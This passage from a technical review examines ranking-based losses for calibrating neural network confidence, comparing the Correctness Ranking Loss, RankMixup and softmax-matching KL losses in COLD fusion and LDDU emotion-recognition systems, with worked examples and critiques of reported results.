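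*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that methods that improve calibration often make wrong predictions harder to detect. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, cut the ECE of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 4.1% to 3.0% but lowered AUROC from 90.8% to 86.9%. Label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower value, lowered AUROC to 81.9%. Both methods reduced the network's confidence in its correct predictions, so those confidence scores overlapped more with the scores of its wrong predictions.

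The Correctness Ranking Loss raised AUROC to 92.9% in the same setting. Averaged over three runs, it improved AUROC, AURC and ECE for all four networks on both datasets. The table also shows the group's own proposal, flat-minima training, which doesn't compare predictions. It looks for network weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss, by training against small harmful changes to the weights and averaging the weights from different points in training.

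| Dataset and network | AURC: ordinary | Ranking loss | Flat minima | ECE: ordinary | Ranking loss | Flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 9.94 | 7.54 | 5.57 | 4.14 | 1.65 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 4.89 | 4.52 | 2.60 | 2.71 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 6.20 | 6.17 | 4.48 | 2.96 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMixer | 8.33 | 6.89 | 4.98 | 3.43 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
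| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 93.90 | 81.02 | 69.51 | 15.71 | 10.96 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 51.97 | 46.17 | 40.80 | 7.19 | 3.93 | 6.07 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.41 | 64.30 | 56.62 | 9.04 | 5.38 | 3.16 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvMixer | 76.96 | 64.20 | 57.15 | 7.42 | 3.99 | 6.40 |

The original gains therefore held, except for a negligible change in AURC for DenseNet on CIFAR-10, which was also one of the weakest cases in the original experiments. But flat-minima training had a lower AURC in every row. Zhu and colleagues were proposing that method, so they had an interest in the result. Even so, flat-minima training never compares two predictions and still did better, which makes it hard to argue that good ranking requires a ranking loss.

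They suggest why regularisation might be enough. During ordinary training of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy kept rising in the last phase while AUROC fell, which they call "reliable overfitting". Flat-minima training largely removed this fall, much as the ranking loss kept AURC from worsening late in training in the original experiments.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that researchers too often look only at inputs from unfamiliar classes, whereas most applications will also produce errors on familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. Zhu and colleagues tested such conditions by training networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and evaluating them on versions with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. On this harder test, the ranking loss raised average AUROC by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the network. ResNet110's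 rose from 79.5% to 82.5%, still about ten points below its value on clean images.

The same group (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended these tests in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*. AURC was again lower with the ranking loss for five of six combinations of network and CIFAR dataset. The exception was again DenseNet on CIFAR-10, with an AURC of 5.71 with the ranking loss and 5.66 without it. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, AURC fell from 124.5 to 118.1 for ResNet-18 and from 119.0 to 110.8 for the larger ResNet-50. ECE fell from about 10% to about 7.5% for both networks.

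The gains disappeared when some classes had far fewer training images than others. The researchers used versions of the CIFAR datasets in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, and combined the ranking loss with three existing methods for such data. AURC got worse in five of six comparisons, though mostly by less than the variation between runs, and AUROC changed by less than one point in either direction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that networks learn the rare classes poorly and so give them low confidence whether the prediction is right or wrong. The correctness targets could make this worse, because images from a rare class will tend to be classified correctly in a low share of epochs, so the loss would push down confidence for the whole class.

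Another group found almost no benefit from the ranking loss. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and measured an ECE of 5.94% with the loss and 5.95% without it. Accuracy was 73.89% in both cases. With unbalanced classes, the loss slightly worsened both measures, raising ECE from 21.7% to 22.0% and lowering accuracy from 47.6% to 46.3%. In a small transformer network, the loss slightly lowered ECE, from 29.5% to 28.5%.

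Their ranking results are harder to interpret. They report an AUC of 98.29% with the loss and 98.34% without it, but they describe the measure as separability between the classes. Zhu and colleagues found AUROC values of only 85% to 90% for separating correct predictions from incorrect ones on CIFAR-100, so the higher figures probably measure how well the network separates the classes. The ECE comparison doesn't have this problem, and it conflicts with the earlier results, where the ranking loss cut ECE on CIFAR-100 by roughly a third to a half. The results with and without the loss are nearly identical, so it probably had little effect on training in this setup. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues were also proposing a rival method, which first trains the network to place images of the same class close together and then fits a classifier with a calibration loss.

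The evidence for a moderate gain in error detection is fairly good on balanced image datasets, although all the independent support comes from one group. There is no good evidence for a gain when classes are very unbalanced.

### Ranking original images above mixed ones

The Correctness Ranking Loss depends on targets that lose information as the network fits its training data. RankMixup avoids them by creating pairs whose order is known in advance. Noh and colleagues blend an image with a second one and assume that the blend is harder to classify than the original. If $p_k$ and $\tilde p_k$ are the softmax outputs for the original and the blend, the loss is

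$$\mathcal{L}_{MRL}=\max\bigl(0,\;\max_k \tilde p_k-\max_k p_k+m\bigr)$$

with a fixed margin $m$. With a margin of 0.1, an original at 0.90 and a blend at 0.85 give a loss of 0.05. The loss is zero once the blend is at 0.80 or below. It replaces the blended labels of ordinary mixup, which Noh and colleagues consider misleading because 70% of one image and 30% of another may not look like a 70–30 mixture of the two classes.

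A second version handles several blends at once. An image that makes up 90% of a blend should be easier to recognise than one that makes up 60%, so the model's confidence should rise with the mixing proportion. Noh and colleagues measure how well it does by adapting normalised discounted cumulative gain, a score for search-engine results that gives more weight to the top of the list. The original image counts as a blend with a proportion of 1, so it should always rank first.

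These pairs remain available even when the network classifies every training image correctly. But the loss compares images by how much they are blended and doesn't take into account whether the network classified them correctly. It still requires higher confidence on a misclassified original than on its blend, and it never compares two originals. Any improvement in ranking real predictions would have to come indirectly, from what the network learns about difficulty in general.

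### Comparing the averages of right and wrong predictions

A simpler variant compares two averages instead of individual predictions. Liang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CURVE*, use it in a system that predicts collisions from driving video. The system outputs an uncertainty score with each prediction, namely the standard deviation of its logits. In each training batch, $u_{\text{cor}}$ is the average score of the correct predictions and $u_{\text{wro}}$ that of the wrong ones. The loss has two parts:

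$$\mathcal{L}_{unc}=\max(0,\;u_{\text{cor}}-u_{\text{wro}}+0.1)+\max(0,\;0.5-u_{\text{wro}})$$

The first part requires wrong predictions to be more uncertain than correct ones by at least 0.1 on average. The second requires the average uncertainty of the wrong predictions to be at least 0.5, so that the scores can't all shrink towards zero. Unlike the Correctness Ranking Loss, this sets a level for one group, but the level is a standard deviation and doesn't measure how often the predictions are right.

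Because the loss compares averages, it can also be zero when the ranking is no better than chance. Suppose three correct predictions have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and two wrong ones have 0.1 and 0.95. The averages are 0.4 and 0.525, so both parts of the loss are zero. But the wrong prediction at 0.1 has lower uncertainty than all three correct ones, and AUROC is only 0.5. The loss also needs at least one error in each batch, since $u_{\text{wro}}$ is otherwise undefined.

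The evidence for this variant is thin. Liang and colleagues plot the uncertainty scores of right and wrong predictions and find them clearly separated, even on a simulated accident dataset that the system had not seen in training. They describe the system as well calibrated on this basis, but separation is evidence of good ranking rather than calibration, and they report no ECE. The simulated dataset has only 91 video sequences, and at 68% accuracy the system got about 29 wrong. Their ablation study removes the uncertainty-based pruning of the system's scene graphs and its correction for weather and other surroundings, but never the ranking loss alone, so the separation may have come from other parts of the system.

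## Matching a whole batch with soft-ranking and KL divergence

The Correctness Ranking Loss compares only 128 of the 8,128 pairs in a batch of 128 examples. A softmax over the batch involves all of them, because each example's share of the total depends on every other example's score. The softmax-matching loss computes one set of shares from the uncertainty scores and another from the correctness targets, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two. Tellamekala and colleagues introduced this loss in COLD fusion and call it soft-ranking. Huang and colleagues adapted it for their own emotion-recognition system, LDDU. Both groups took the idea from research on search engines.

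### A softmax over examples, not classes

A search engine scores each page for a query and sorts the pages by score. Many early methods trained the scores by comparing pages two at a time. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, argued that training should use whole lists because ranking is a task on lists.

ListNet treats the order of a list as random. It fills first place by drawing an item with probability proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the item's score, then fills second place from the remaining items by the same rule, and so on. An item's probability of coming first, called its top-one probability, is therefore the softmax of its score over the whole list.

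Three pages with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 have top-one probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The chance of getting all three in that order is 0.66 × 0.71 = 0.47, where 0.71 is the second page's chance of ranking ahead of the third. ListNet could compare the probabilities of complete orders, but a list of 128 items has 128! of them, a number with 216 digits, so it compares the 128 top-one probabilities instead.

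These probabilities are a smooth substitute for rank. An item's rank changes only when its score passes another item's, so a small change in the score usually has no effect, and the gradient is zero. The top-one probability changes whenever the score does, which gives gradient descent a usable gradient.

In a ranking loss, the softmax runs over different examples. If three images have uncertainty scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the first image gets 0.66, which is the chance of drawing it as the most uncertain of the three, not the probability that the network has misclassified it. A classifier with the same values as logits for cat, dog and fox would output the same three numbers, but its softmax runs over the possible classes of one image. Adding a fourth image with an uncertainty score of 2.0 to the ranking lowers the first image's share to 0.40, although neither that image nor the network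 has changed.

The two uses are easy to confuse. Optax, a library for training neural networks, has a ranking softmax loss whose "logits" inputs are the scores of the items in a list. The appendix to LDDU describes the ranking constraint as applying to the order of class labels, such as "very negative" to "very positive", but the equations rank the examples in a batch.

### What the guarantee from search covers

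ListNet turns the relevance labels into a target distribution $P_y$ and minimises the cross-entropy between it and the top-one probabilities $P_s$:

$$\ell = -\sum_i P_y(i)\,\ln P_s(i)$$

This equals $\text{KL}(P_y\,\|\,P_s)$ plus a term that depends only on the labels, so minimising either one trains the scores in the same way.

Researchers had considered this loss only loosely related to the measures that they use to judge search results. The connection is closer than that when each page is simply relevant or not, as Bruch, Wang and colleagues showed in *An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (2019). Suppose that only page $r$ is relevant. Its rank is 1 plus the number of pages with higher scores, and

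$$\text{rank}(r) = 1+\#\{i : s_i > s_r\} \;\le\; \sum_i e^{s_i-s_r} = \frac{1}{P_s(r)}$$

The inequality holds because every page with a higher score adds more than 1 to the sum, page $r$ itself adds exactly 1, and the rest add a positive amount. The reciprocal of the rank, a common measure of search quality, is therefore at least $P_s(r)$. If the second page in the example above is relevant, its reciprocal rank is 0.5 and its top-one probability is 0.24. Raising the top-one probability raises this lower bound on the reciprocal rank.

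Bruch and colleagues extend the proof to several relevant pages and to normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), the search measure that RankMixup adapts. They state that the bound does not hold for graded labels, such as relevance on a scale from 0 to 4. Consistent with this, ListNet's loss came closer to LambdaMART, a stronger ranking method, when they changed every non-zero grade to 1. LambdaMART's lead in NDCG, measured on the top five results, shrank from 5.3% to 3.1% on one collection of about 30,000 queries and from 1.7% to 0.7% on another of similar size.

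In *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence*, Pu, Lian and colleagues (2025) cite a further result that the softmax loss is consistent with the unnormalised form of NDCG, meaning that with enough data, minimising the loss leads to the best order by that measure. They too work with binary relevance.

COLD fusion and LDDU cite Bruch and colleagues, but the bound doesn't cover these methods, because their correctness targets (errors and frequencies) are graded. These search measures also give most weight to the top of the list, which would suit a doctor who has time to check only the four most uncertain diagnoses. AUROC instead gives equal weight to every pair of a right and a wrong prediction.

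### Gaussian features in COLD fusion

COLD fusion uses video and sound to estimate the valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how active) of a person's apparent emotion. The face may be more informative at one moment and the voice at another, such as when a mask covers the mouth. The system therefore needs an uncertainty score for each modality (face or voice) at each moment.

For every frame $i$ of a clip, one recurrent network processes the face and another processes the voice. Each outputs a mean vector $\mu^i$ and a variance vector $(\sigma^i)^2$, which together define a normal distribution over features. During training, the system draws a feature vector $h^i$ at random from each distribution. At test time it uses the mean. It combines the two modalities as

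$$f^i = w^i\,h_V^i + (1-w^i)\,h_A^i,\qquad w^i=\frac{\|\sigma_V^i\|^2}{\|\sigma_V^i\|^2+\|\sigma_A^i\|^2}$$

where $V$ stands for visual, $A$ for audio, and $w^i$ is the weight of the face. If the norm is 0.8 for the face and 1.6 for the voice, the face gets a weight of 0.2 and the voice 0.8.

COLD fusion gives more weight to the modality with the larger variance, because Tellamekala and colleagues treat variance as a measure of how much information a frame contributes. In their example, a speaker's tone stays neutral while the facial expression changes, so the face contains more information about emotion. The uncertainty score, $1/\|\sigma^i\|$, therefore falls as the variance grows.

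### Matching variances to errors

Ordinary training doesn't give the variances this meaning, so Tellamekala and colleagues add a loss that does. For a clip of $N$ frames they first collect each modality's prediction errors and uncertainty scores:

$$D_V=[d_V^1,\dots,d_V^N],\qquad S_V=\left[\frac{1}{\|\sigma_V^1\|},\dots,\frac{1}{\|\sigma_V^N\|}\right]$$

They consider it a poor idea to match these vectors directly, because errors and variances describe different things and have different scales. Instead they apply a softmax to each vector, which gives distributions $P_D$ and $P_S$ over the frames, and minimise the KL divergence in both directions:

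$$L_{CO}=\text{KL}(P_D\,\|\,P_S)+\text{KL}(P_S\,\|\,P_D)$$

The first term is large when a frame has a large share of the error but a small share of the uncertainty. The second is large when a frame has too much uncertainty for its error.

Take three frames with squared errors of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, and two possible sets of uncertainty scores:

| Frame | Error | Share of error | Scores in matching order | Share | Scores in reverse order | Share |
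|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear face | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 0.47 |
| Turned face | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Masked face | 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.25 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The loss is 0.006 when the scores are in matching order and 0.458 when they are reversed. The first loss is slightly above zero because the shares are close but not equal.

Tellamekala and colleagues apply this loss three times, to the face frames, to the voice frames, and to a combined list of $2N$ entries. The combined list matters for fusion because the first two losses compare frames only within a modality. They wouldn't change if every face frame's uncertainty score rose by the same amount, so they provide no basis for choosing which modality to trust. The same formula implements both calibration and ordinal ranking, which the paper presents as separate constraints, and the three applications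 differ only in which frames share a softmax.

The paper defines $S$ with the norm of $\sigma$ in one place and the norm of $\sigma^2$ in others, so anyone reimplementing the loss has to choose between them, and the choice changes the softmax inputs. They also have to decide whether to stop the gradient from flowing through the errors. The paper expresses the constraints as a choice of variances alone but doesn't mention stopping this gradient. If it isn't stopped, training could also reduce the mismatch by changing the errors, for example by making a prediction worse on a frame with high uncertainty.

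### The full objective and variance collapse

The complete training objective has five terms:

$$L_{total}=L_{emo}+\lambda_V L_{CO_V}+\lambda_A L_{CO_A}+\lambda_{AV}L_{CO_{AV}}+\lambda_R L_{regu}$$

The first, $L_{emo}$, is the ordinary prediction loss for the face, the voice and the combination. For regression, it is the sum of squared error and one minus the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). The CCC between predictions and labels is 1 when they agree exactly. Unlike ordinary correlation, it falls if the predictions follow the labels but are consistently too high or cover too narrow a range.

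The last term prevents variance collapse. Because training draws features at random, a large variance adds noise to the gradients, and a network can reduce the noise by shrinking all its variances towards zero. The regulariser is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. For each feature dimension it is

$$L_{regu}=-\tfrac12\left(1+\ln\sigma^2-\mu^2-\sigma^2\right)$$

With a mean of 0, this is zero at a variance of 1 and rises to 1.81 at a variance of 0.01.

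Collapse would be especially harmful here because the uncertainty score is the inverse of the variance norm. Two frames with norms of 0.010 and 0.011, a difference of only a tenth, have uncertainty scores of 100 and 91, and a softmax over those scores would give the first frame nearly all of the probability.

Tellamekala and colleagues searched for weights for the additional terms between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{5}$ and chose small ones, 0.001 for each matching loss and 0.0001 for the regulariser. They tuned them on IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations, and reused them on AVEC 2019, a set of spontaneous recordings of German, Hungarian and Chinese speakers.

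### Effects on emotion recognition

COLD fusion improved the predictions on both datasets. The AVEC test labels are not public, so the AVEC results below are for the validation set, which has only German and Hungarian speakers. Feature fusion joins the face and voice features before the recurrent network, context fusion joins the outputs of two recurrent networks, and prediction fusion averages their final predictions, weighted by confidence. For the last column, Tellamekala and colleagues drew masks on half of the face images, although no system was trained on masked faces.

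| Method | Average CCC | Average CCC, half the faces masked |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fusion | 0.512 | 0.364 |
| Prediction fusion | 0.584 | 0.454 |
| Context fusion | 0.599 | 0.445 |
| COLD fusion | 0.636 | 0.528 |

Without masks, COLD fusion also beat a transformer that the group adapted for the comparison (0.610) and narrowly beat the winners of the AVEC 2019 challenge (0.629). On the IEMOCAP test set, it scored 0.613, compared with 0.588 for context fusion. A paired test comparing the two on the AVEC validation data gave p-values of 0.0001 for valence and 0.002 for arousal. These p-values account for variation in the data, but the tables don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

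The masks are the more informative test because they degrade only one modality. COLD fusion lost 17% of its score, while the other methods lost 22% to 29%. Its advantage was much larger in valence (0.491 against 0.385 for the next best method) than in arousal (0.574 against 0.545). In a plotted example, the face's weight dropped when the mask appeared and recovered when it went away. This is what the loss should achieve, and it happened with a kind of noise that was new to the system.

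The ablation study, also on AVEC, removes parts of the objective:

| Terms in the objective | Valence CCC | Arousal CCC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.605 | 0.661 |
| Without the losses within each modality | 0.573 | 0.615 |
| Without the loss across modalities | 0.580 | 0.609 |
| Without the variance regulariser | 0.541 | 0.595 |
| Without any of them | 0.517 | 0.578 |

Without any of the extra terms, the average CCC is 0.548, well below the 0.599 of context fusion, which doesn't use variances. Using variances without constraints therefore made fusion worse. Removing either kind of matching loss lowers the average to about 0.594, close to that of context fusion.

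The regulariser had the largest single effect. Without it, adding all three matching losses raised the average only from 0.548 to 0.568. The matching losses seem to need it, which is plausible because an inverse grows without bound near zero. But the regulariser wasn't tested on its own, so it's unclear how much of the rise from 0.548 to 0.633 would have happened without any ranking loss.

COLD fusion also improved the classification of emotions into categories. On CMU-MOSEI, a collection of 23,453 clips from YouTube monologues, its average weighted accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 65.3% for context fusion. Nearly nine tenths of that gain came from fear and surprise, where accuracy rose by about 15 points each. Accuracy fell slightly for happiness and sadness, and by two points for disgust. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 44.5% to 46.1%. Adding the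 method to an existing sentiment-analysis system raised two-class accuracy from 84.9% to 85.8%.

These results concern emotion recognition and test the loss only indirectly. Tellamekala and colleagues illustrate the ranking with plots of example clips, in which the weights shift towards the modality with the smaller error. They report ECE for the classifiers' softmax outputs but not for the variances that the loss trains, and they don't report AUROC, AURC or a correlation between variance and error.

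### LDDU matches variance to a record of correct answers

LDDU recognises emotions in clips that may show several at once, such as sadness and anger, using images, sound and text. A preliminary classifier predicts the emotions in each clip. LDDU then represents each emotion in each modality as a distribution with a mean and a variance, which gives 18 distributions for six emotions and three modalities. A contrastive loss pulls distributions for the same emotion together and pushes those for different emotions apart. Two more classifiers then predict the emotions, one from the means and one from the variances.

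For a batch of $B$ clips, LDDU computes three vectors:

$$S=\left[\frac{1}{\|\sigma_1\|},\dots,\frac{1}{\|\sigma_B\|}\right],\quad D=[1-d_1,\dots,1-d_B],\quad R=[r_1,\dots,r_B]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ contains the clip's variances from all modalities, $d_i$ is the preliminary classifier's current error on the clip, and $r_i$ is the share of its predictions on the clip so far in training that were correct. The loss matches both $S$ and $D$ to $R$:

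$$L_{ocl}=\text{KL}(P_D\,\|\,P_R)+\text{KL}(P_R\,\|\,P_D)+\text{KL}(P_S\,\|\,P_R)+\text{KL}(P_R\,\|\,P_S)$$

The two terms that match $S$ to $R$ train the variances, which the system can compute for any new clip. The two that match $D$ to $R$ push the preliminary classifier to keep relatively larger errors on clips it has often got wrong, which looks more like regularisation. They don't train a score that the system can compute for new clips, because computing $d_i$ requires the correct labels.

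LDDU counts how often the classifier is correct on each clip throughout training, whereas COLD fusion uses only the current error. Because LDDU's record is a count, gradient descent can't change it to reduce the loss. But the LDDU paper doesn't specify whether a prediction is correct when the classifier gets five of a clip's six labels right.

The full objective is the loss on the final prediction plus 0.1 times $L_{ocl}$, 0.1 times the preliminary classifier's loss, and 0.8 times the contrastive loss.

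### Opposite readings of the same variance

Both systems feed $1/\|\sigma\|$ into a softmax and match the result by KL divergence in both directions, so the formulas look almost the same. But the inverse norm means opposite things in the two systems:

| | COLD fusion | LDDU |
|---|---|---|
| The softmax runs over | frames of one clip | clips in a batch of 128 |
| Training matches $1/\lVert\sigma\rVert$ to | prediction error | share of correct predictions |
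| $1/\lVert\sigma\rVert$ is therefore | an uncertainty score | a confidence score |
| High variance means | an informative input | an uncertain input |

If a masked face gives a large error, COLD fusion trains the face's variance to be small, while LDDU would train it to be large. Combining the vector $S$ from one paper with the targets from the other would therefore train the ranking backwards.

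Either convention can work, because the loss determines what a network's variance output means. LDDU's is closer to ordinary usage, in which a wide distribution represents an ambiguous input. COLD fusion samples its features using the learned variance, so its convention adds the most noise to the modality it relies on most. The prediction loss therefore tends to shrink the same variances that the matching loss enlarges, which may partly explain why the regulariser matters so much.

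### The fusion weight that needs the answer

LDDU makes its final prediction by mixing the prediction from the means, $\hat y^{\mu}$, with the prediction from the variances, $\hat y^{\sigma}$:

$$\hat y_i = d_i\,\hat y_i^{\mu} + (1-d_i)\,\hat y_i^{\sigma}$$

The weight $d_i$ is the preliminary classifier's error, so computing it requires the correct labels, which are available in training but not when the system processes a new clip. Neither the method section nor the appendix specifies what replaces $d_i$ at test time. Huang and colleagues give example values of the vector $D$ for one clip (0.23 for sadness, 0.41 for anger and 0.82 for disgust) but don't explain how the system would obtain them without the labels. Their released code may settle the question. This matters because an evaluation that computed $d_i$ from the test labels would give the system information about the right answers.

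The formula also conflicts with the argument for it. Huang and colleagues argue that when a clip is highly uncertain, its mean becomes blurred and its variance becomes the better guide. But such a clip has a large $d_i$, which makes the formula put more weight on the mean.

### What LDDU's loss contributed

On CMU-MOSEI, LDDU had a micro-F1 of 0.587, compared with 0.581 for CARAT, the best earlier system. Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all clips and emotions, then takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When the researchers didn't first align the three modalities in time, LDDU still scored 0.587 and CARAT fell to 0.544. On M³ED, a set of emotional dialogues, the scores were 0.807 and 0.788.

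The ablation study uses the aligned version of CMU-MOSEI:

| Matching loss | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.483 | 0.672 | 0.510 | 0.580 |
| Variance to record of correct predictions | 0.484 | 0.641 | 0.532 | 0.581 |
| Current error to record of correct predictions | 0.490 | 0.647 | 0.533 | 0.584 |
| Full loss | 0.494 | 0.647 | 0.531 | 0.587 |

Removing the loss lowered micro-F1 by 0.007 and accuracy by about one point, but raised precision. The loss therefore mainly helped the system find more of the emotions present, though it also caused more false alarms.

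Even this small gain may be overstated, because a precision of 0.647 and a recall of 0.531 have a harmonic mean of 0.583, not the published 0.587. The same calculation reproduces the published micro-F1 to within 0.001 for eleven of the twelve reduced versions of the system in the ablation study. If 0.583 is correct, the gain from the loss is about 0.003, and the lead over CARAT on aligned data is about 0.002. The micro-F1 on unaligned data is consistent with its precision and recall, so the much larger lead there isn't affected.

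The second row of the table matters most for ranking-based calibration because it isolates the part of the loss that trains a usable confidence score. That part raised micro-F1 by 0.001. The other part, which works on the preliminary classifier's errors, raised it by more when used alone.

LDDU reports accuracy, precision, recall and micro-F1, but no measure of calibration or ranking. Its results therefore don't show whether the variances became better indicators of error, which would have made the small gain in F1 unimportant. Huang and colleagues call this part of the system "uncertainty calibration" and infer from the better predictions that the variance now follows the uncertainty. Better predictions are weak evidence for that, since regularisation could also produce them.

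### Later work on emotion recognition

LDDU appeared in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025 under a slightly different title, *Latent Distribution Decouple for Uncertain-Aware Multimodal Multi-label Emotion Recognition*. It is still the clearest reuse of COLD fusion's loss. Two systems from 2026 address the same problem of how much to trust the face, voice or text, but they don't compare examples through a softmax.

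*EmoEUS* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also learns a mean and a variance for each modality of each utterance and, like LDDU, treats high variance as a sign of low reliability. With variances of 3 for the face and 1 each for the voice and the text, its formula gives the face a weight of 0.25 and the other two 0.37 each, whereas COLD fusion would give the face the most weight.

To train the variances, the method computes the average distribution for each emotion in each modality and measures how far an utterance lies from the average for its own emotion. The loss is the squared difference between this distance and a learned scale factor times the square root of the predicted variance. Each utterance therefore has its own numerical target, and the loss does not compare one utterance's uncertainty with another's. The target measures how unusual an utterance is for its emotion, which may differ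 from how likely the system is to get it wrong. For example, an unusual shout of anger would get a high variance even if the anger were unmistakable.

Adding this loss raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.3% on IEMOCAP and from 67.8% to 68.3% on MELD, a dataset of dialogue from the television series *Friends*. LDDU's loss raised accuracy by about as much. EmoEUS describes its uncertainty estimates as well calibrated but, like LDDU, reports no calibration measure.

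In *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026), each modality outputs an amount of evidence for each emotion. Little evidence means high uncertainty, and the rule for combining evidence gives more influence to the more certain modality. The method also uses KL divergence, but on one input at a time, to pull the system towards total uncertainty when it has no evidence. As the researchers corrupted the inputs more heavily, the predicted uncertainty rose towards its maximum of 1. They also report that ECE, a direct measure of calibration, fell from 0.153 to 0.042.

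## What the softmax-matching loss enforces

The softmax-matching loss trains the differences between uncertainty scores to equal the differences between correctness targets. This is stricter than requiring the right order, but weaker than calibration, because all the scores can be too high or too low by the same amount without increasing the loss.

### When the loss is zero

Take a batch of $n$ examples with targets $t_i$ and scores $s_i$. The two must point the same way, so uncertainty scores go with errors, and confidences go with shares of correct predictions. Let $P$ be the softmax of the targets and $Q$ the softmax of the scores. The sum of the two KL divergences is

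$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i (P_i-Q_i)\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}=\sum_i (P_i-Q_i)(t_i-s_i)$$

The first step collects terms. The second uses $\ln P_i = t_i - \ln\sum_j e^{t_j}$ and an expression of the same form for $\ln Q_i$. The log-sum terms are the same for every example, and they cancel because $P$ and $Q$ both sum to 1.

The loss is zero exactly when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. That requires $e^{s_i}/e^{t_i}$ to be the same for every example, so

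$$s_i=t_i+c$$

for some constant $c$.

Close to zero, the loss has a simple approximation. Let $d_i=s_i-t_i$ be the gap between score and target, and let $\bar d=\sum_i P_i d_i$ be its average, weighted by $P$. For small gaps, $Q_i$ is approximately $P_i(1+d_i-\bar d)$. Putting this into the formula above gives

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\approx\sum_i P_i\,(d_i-\bar d)^2$$

This is the variance of the gap, and each direction of the KL divergence contributes half of it. Pu and colleagues use a similar expansion for the softmax loss in search. The second-order term of their expansion around equal scores is half the ordinary variance of the scores.

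### Four predictions

Suppose four predictions have targets of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the scores are confidences. The softmax of the targets is 0.342, 0.280, 0.208 and 0.170. Here is the two-way loss for six sets of scores:

| Scores | Compared with the targets | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 | equal | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.50, 0.20, 0.00 | each 0.2 too low | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.29, 0.31 | last two in the wrong order | 0.005 |
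| 1.00, 0.70, 0.30, 0.00 | right order, gaps too wide | 0.012 |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 | right order, each halved | 0.018 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | right order, gaps far too narrow | 0.065 |

The second row is badly calibrated, but the loss does not penalize it. If the targets are the true correctness likelihoods, the second row's Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome) would be 0.04 worse than the first row's.

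The last row is in perfect order, yet its loss is 14 times that of the only misordered row. A network can therefore reduce this loss while making its ranking worse. Under the variance approximation, the loss depends on how much the gaps between score and target vary. These gaps are 0, 0, −0.11 and 0.11 in the misordered row, but range from 0.09 to 0.76 in the last row.

The fourth row shows how this loss differs from the Correctness Ranking Loss of Moon and colleagues. Their loss is zero for those scores because it only requires confidences to be at least as far apart as the targets. The softmax-matching loss penalises gaps that are too wide as well as too narrow.

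The halved scores have a correlation of 1 with the targets, so they would satisfy the calibration constraint of Tellamekala and colleagues, but the loss penalises them. The softmax removes a constant offset between errors and uncertainty scores, but not a difference in scale. The loss reaches zero only if the inverse variance norm rises by 0.3 whenever the error rises by 0.3.

Tellamekala and colleagues argue that their loss goes beyond the Correctness Ranking Loss by imposing calibration as well as ranking. Their loss does constrain the size of the differences between scores in both directions, but it can't make a score equal the expected error, which is what they mean by calibrated uncertainty.

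### How the gradient moves the scores

For one direction of the divergence, the gradient with respect to the score of example $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}{\partial s_j}=Q_j-P_j$$

Gradient descent raises an example's score when its share of the scores is smaller than its share of the targets, and lowers it when its share is larger. With the scores 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the negative gradients are +0.088, +0.029, −0.041 and −0.076, so training spreads the scores apart. These gradients sum to zero, as they do in every batch, because both sets of shares sum to 1, so the loss never directly moves the average score up or down.

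The other direction of the divergence has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{\partial s_j}=Q_j\Bigl(d_j-\sum_i Q_i d_i\Bigr)$$

The softmax-matching loss lowers a score that exceeds its target by more than the batch average. Whether the loss raises or lowers a score, its pull grows with the mismatch. A mismatch of 0.02 produces about a tenth of the pull of a mismatch of 0.2, whereas the Correctness Ranking Loss pulls equally hard in both cases. The weaker pull on small mismatches is an advantage when small differences between targets are mostly noise.

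The constant $c$ is shared only by examples that appear in the same softmax. LDDU computes its softmax over a batch of clips, so if the batches are reshuffled every epoch, each clip is grouped with many others and a single constant has to fit them all. COLD fusion computes the softmax over the frames of one clip. Frames from different clips are never compared, so the loss can be zero even if the uncertainty scores are all 0.5 too high in one clip and all correct in another. Sorting the frames of both clips together could then give a poor ranking. This doesn't affect fusion, which only compares the face and the voice within a clip.

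When the scores are confidences, they cannot exceed 1, which partly restricts their level, as with the pairwise loss. The inverse norms in COLD fusion and LDDU have no such limit.

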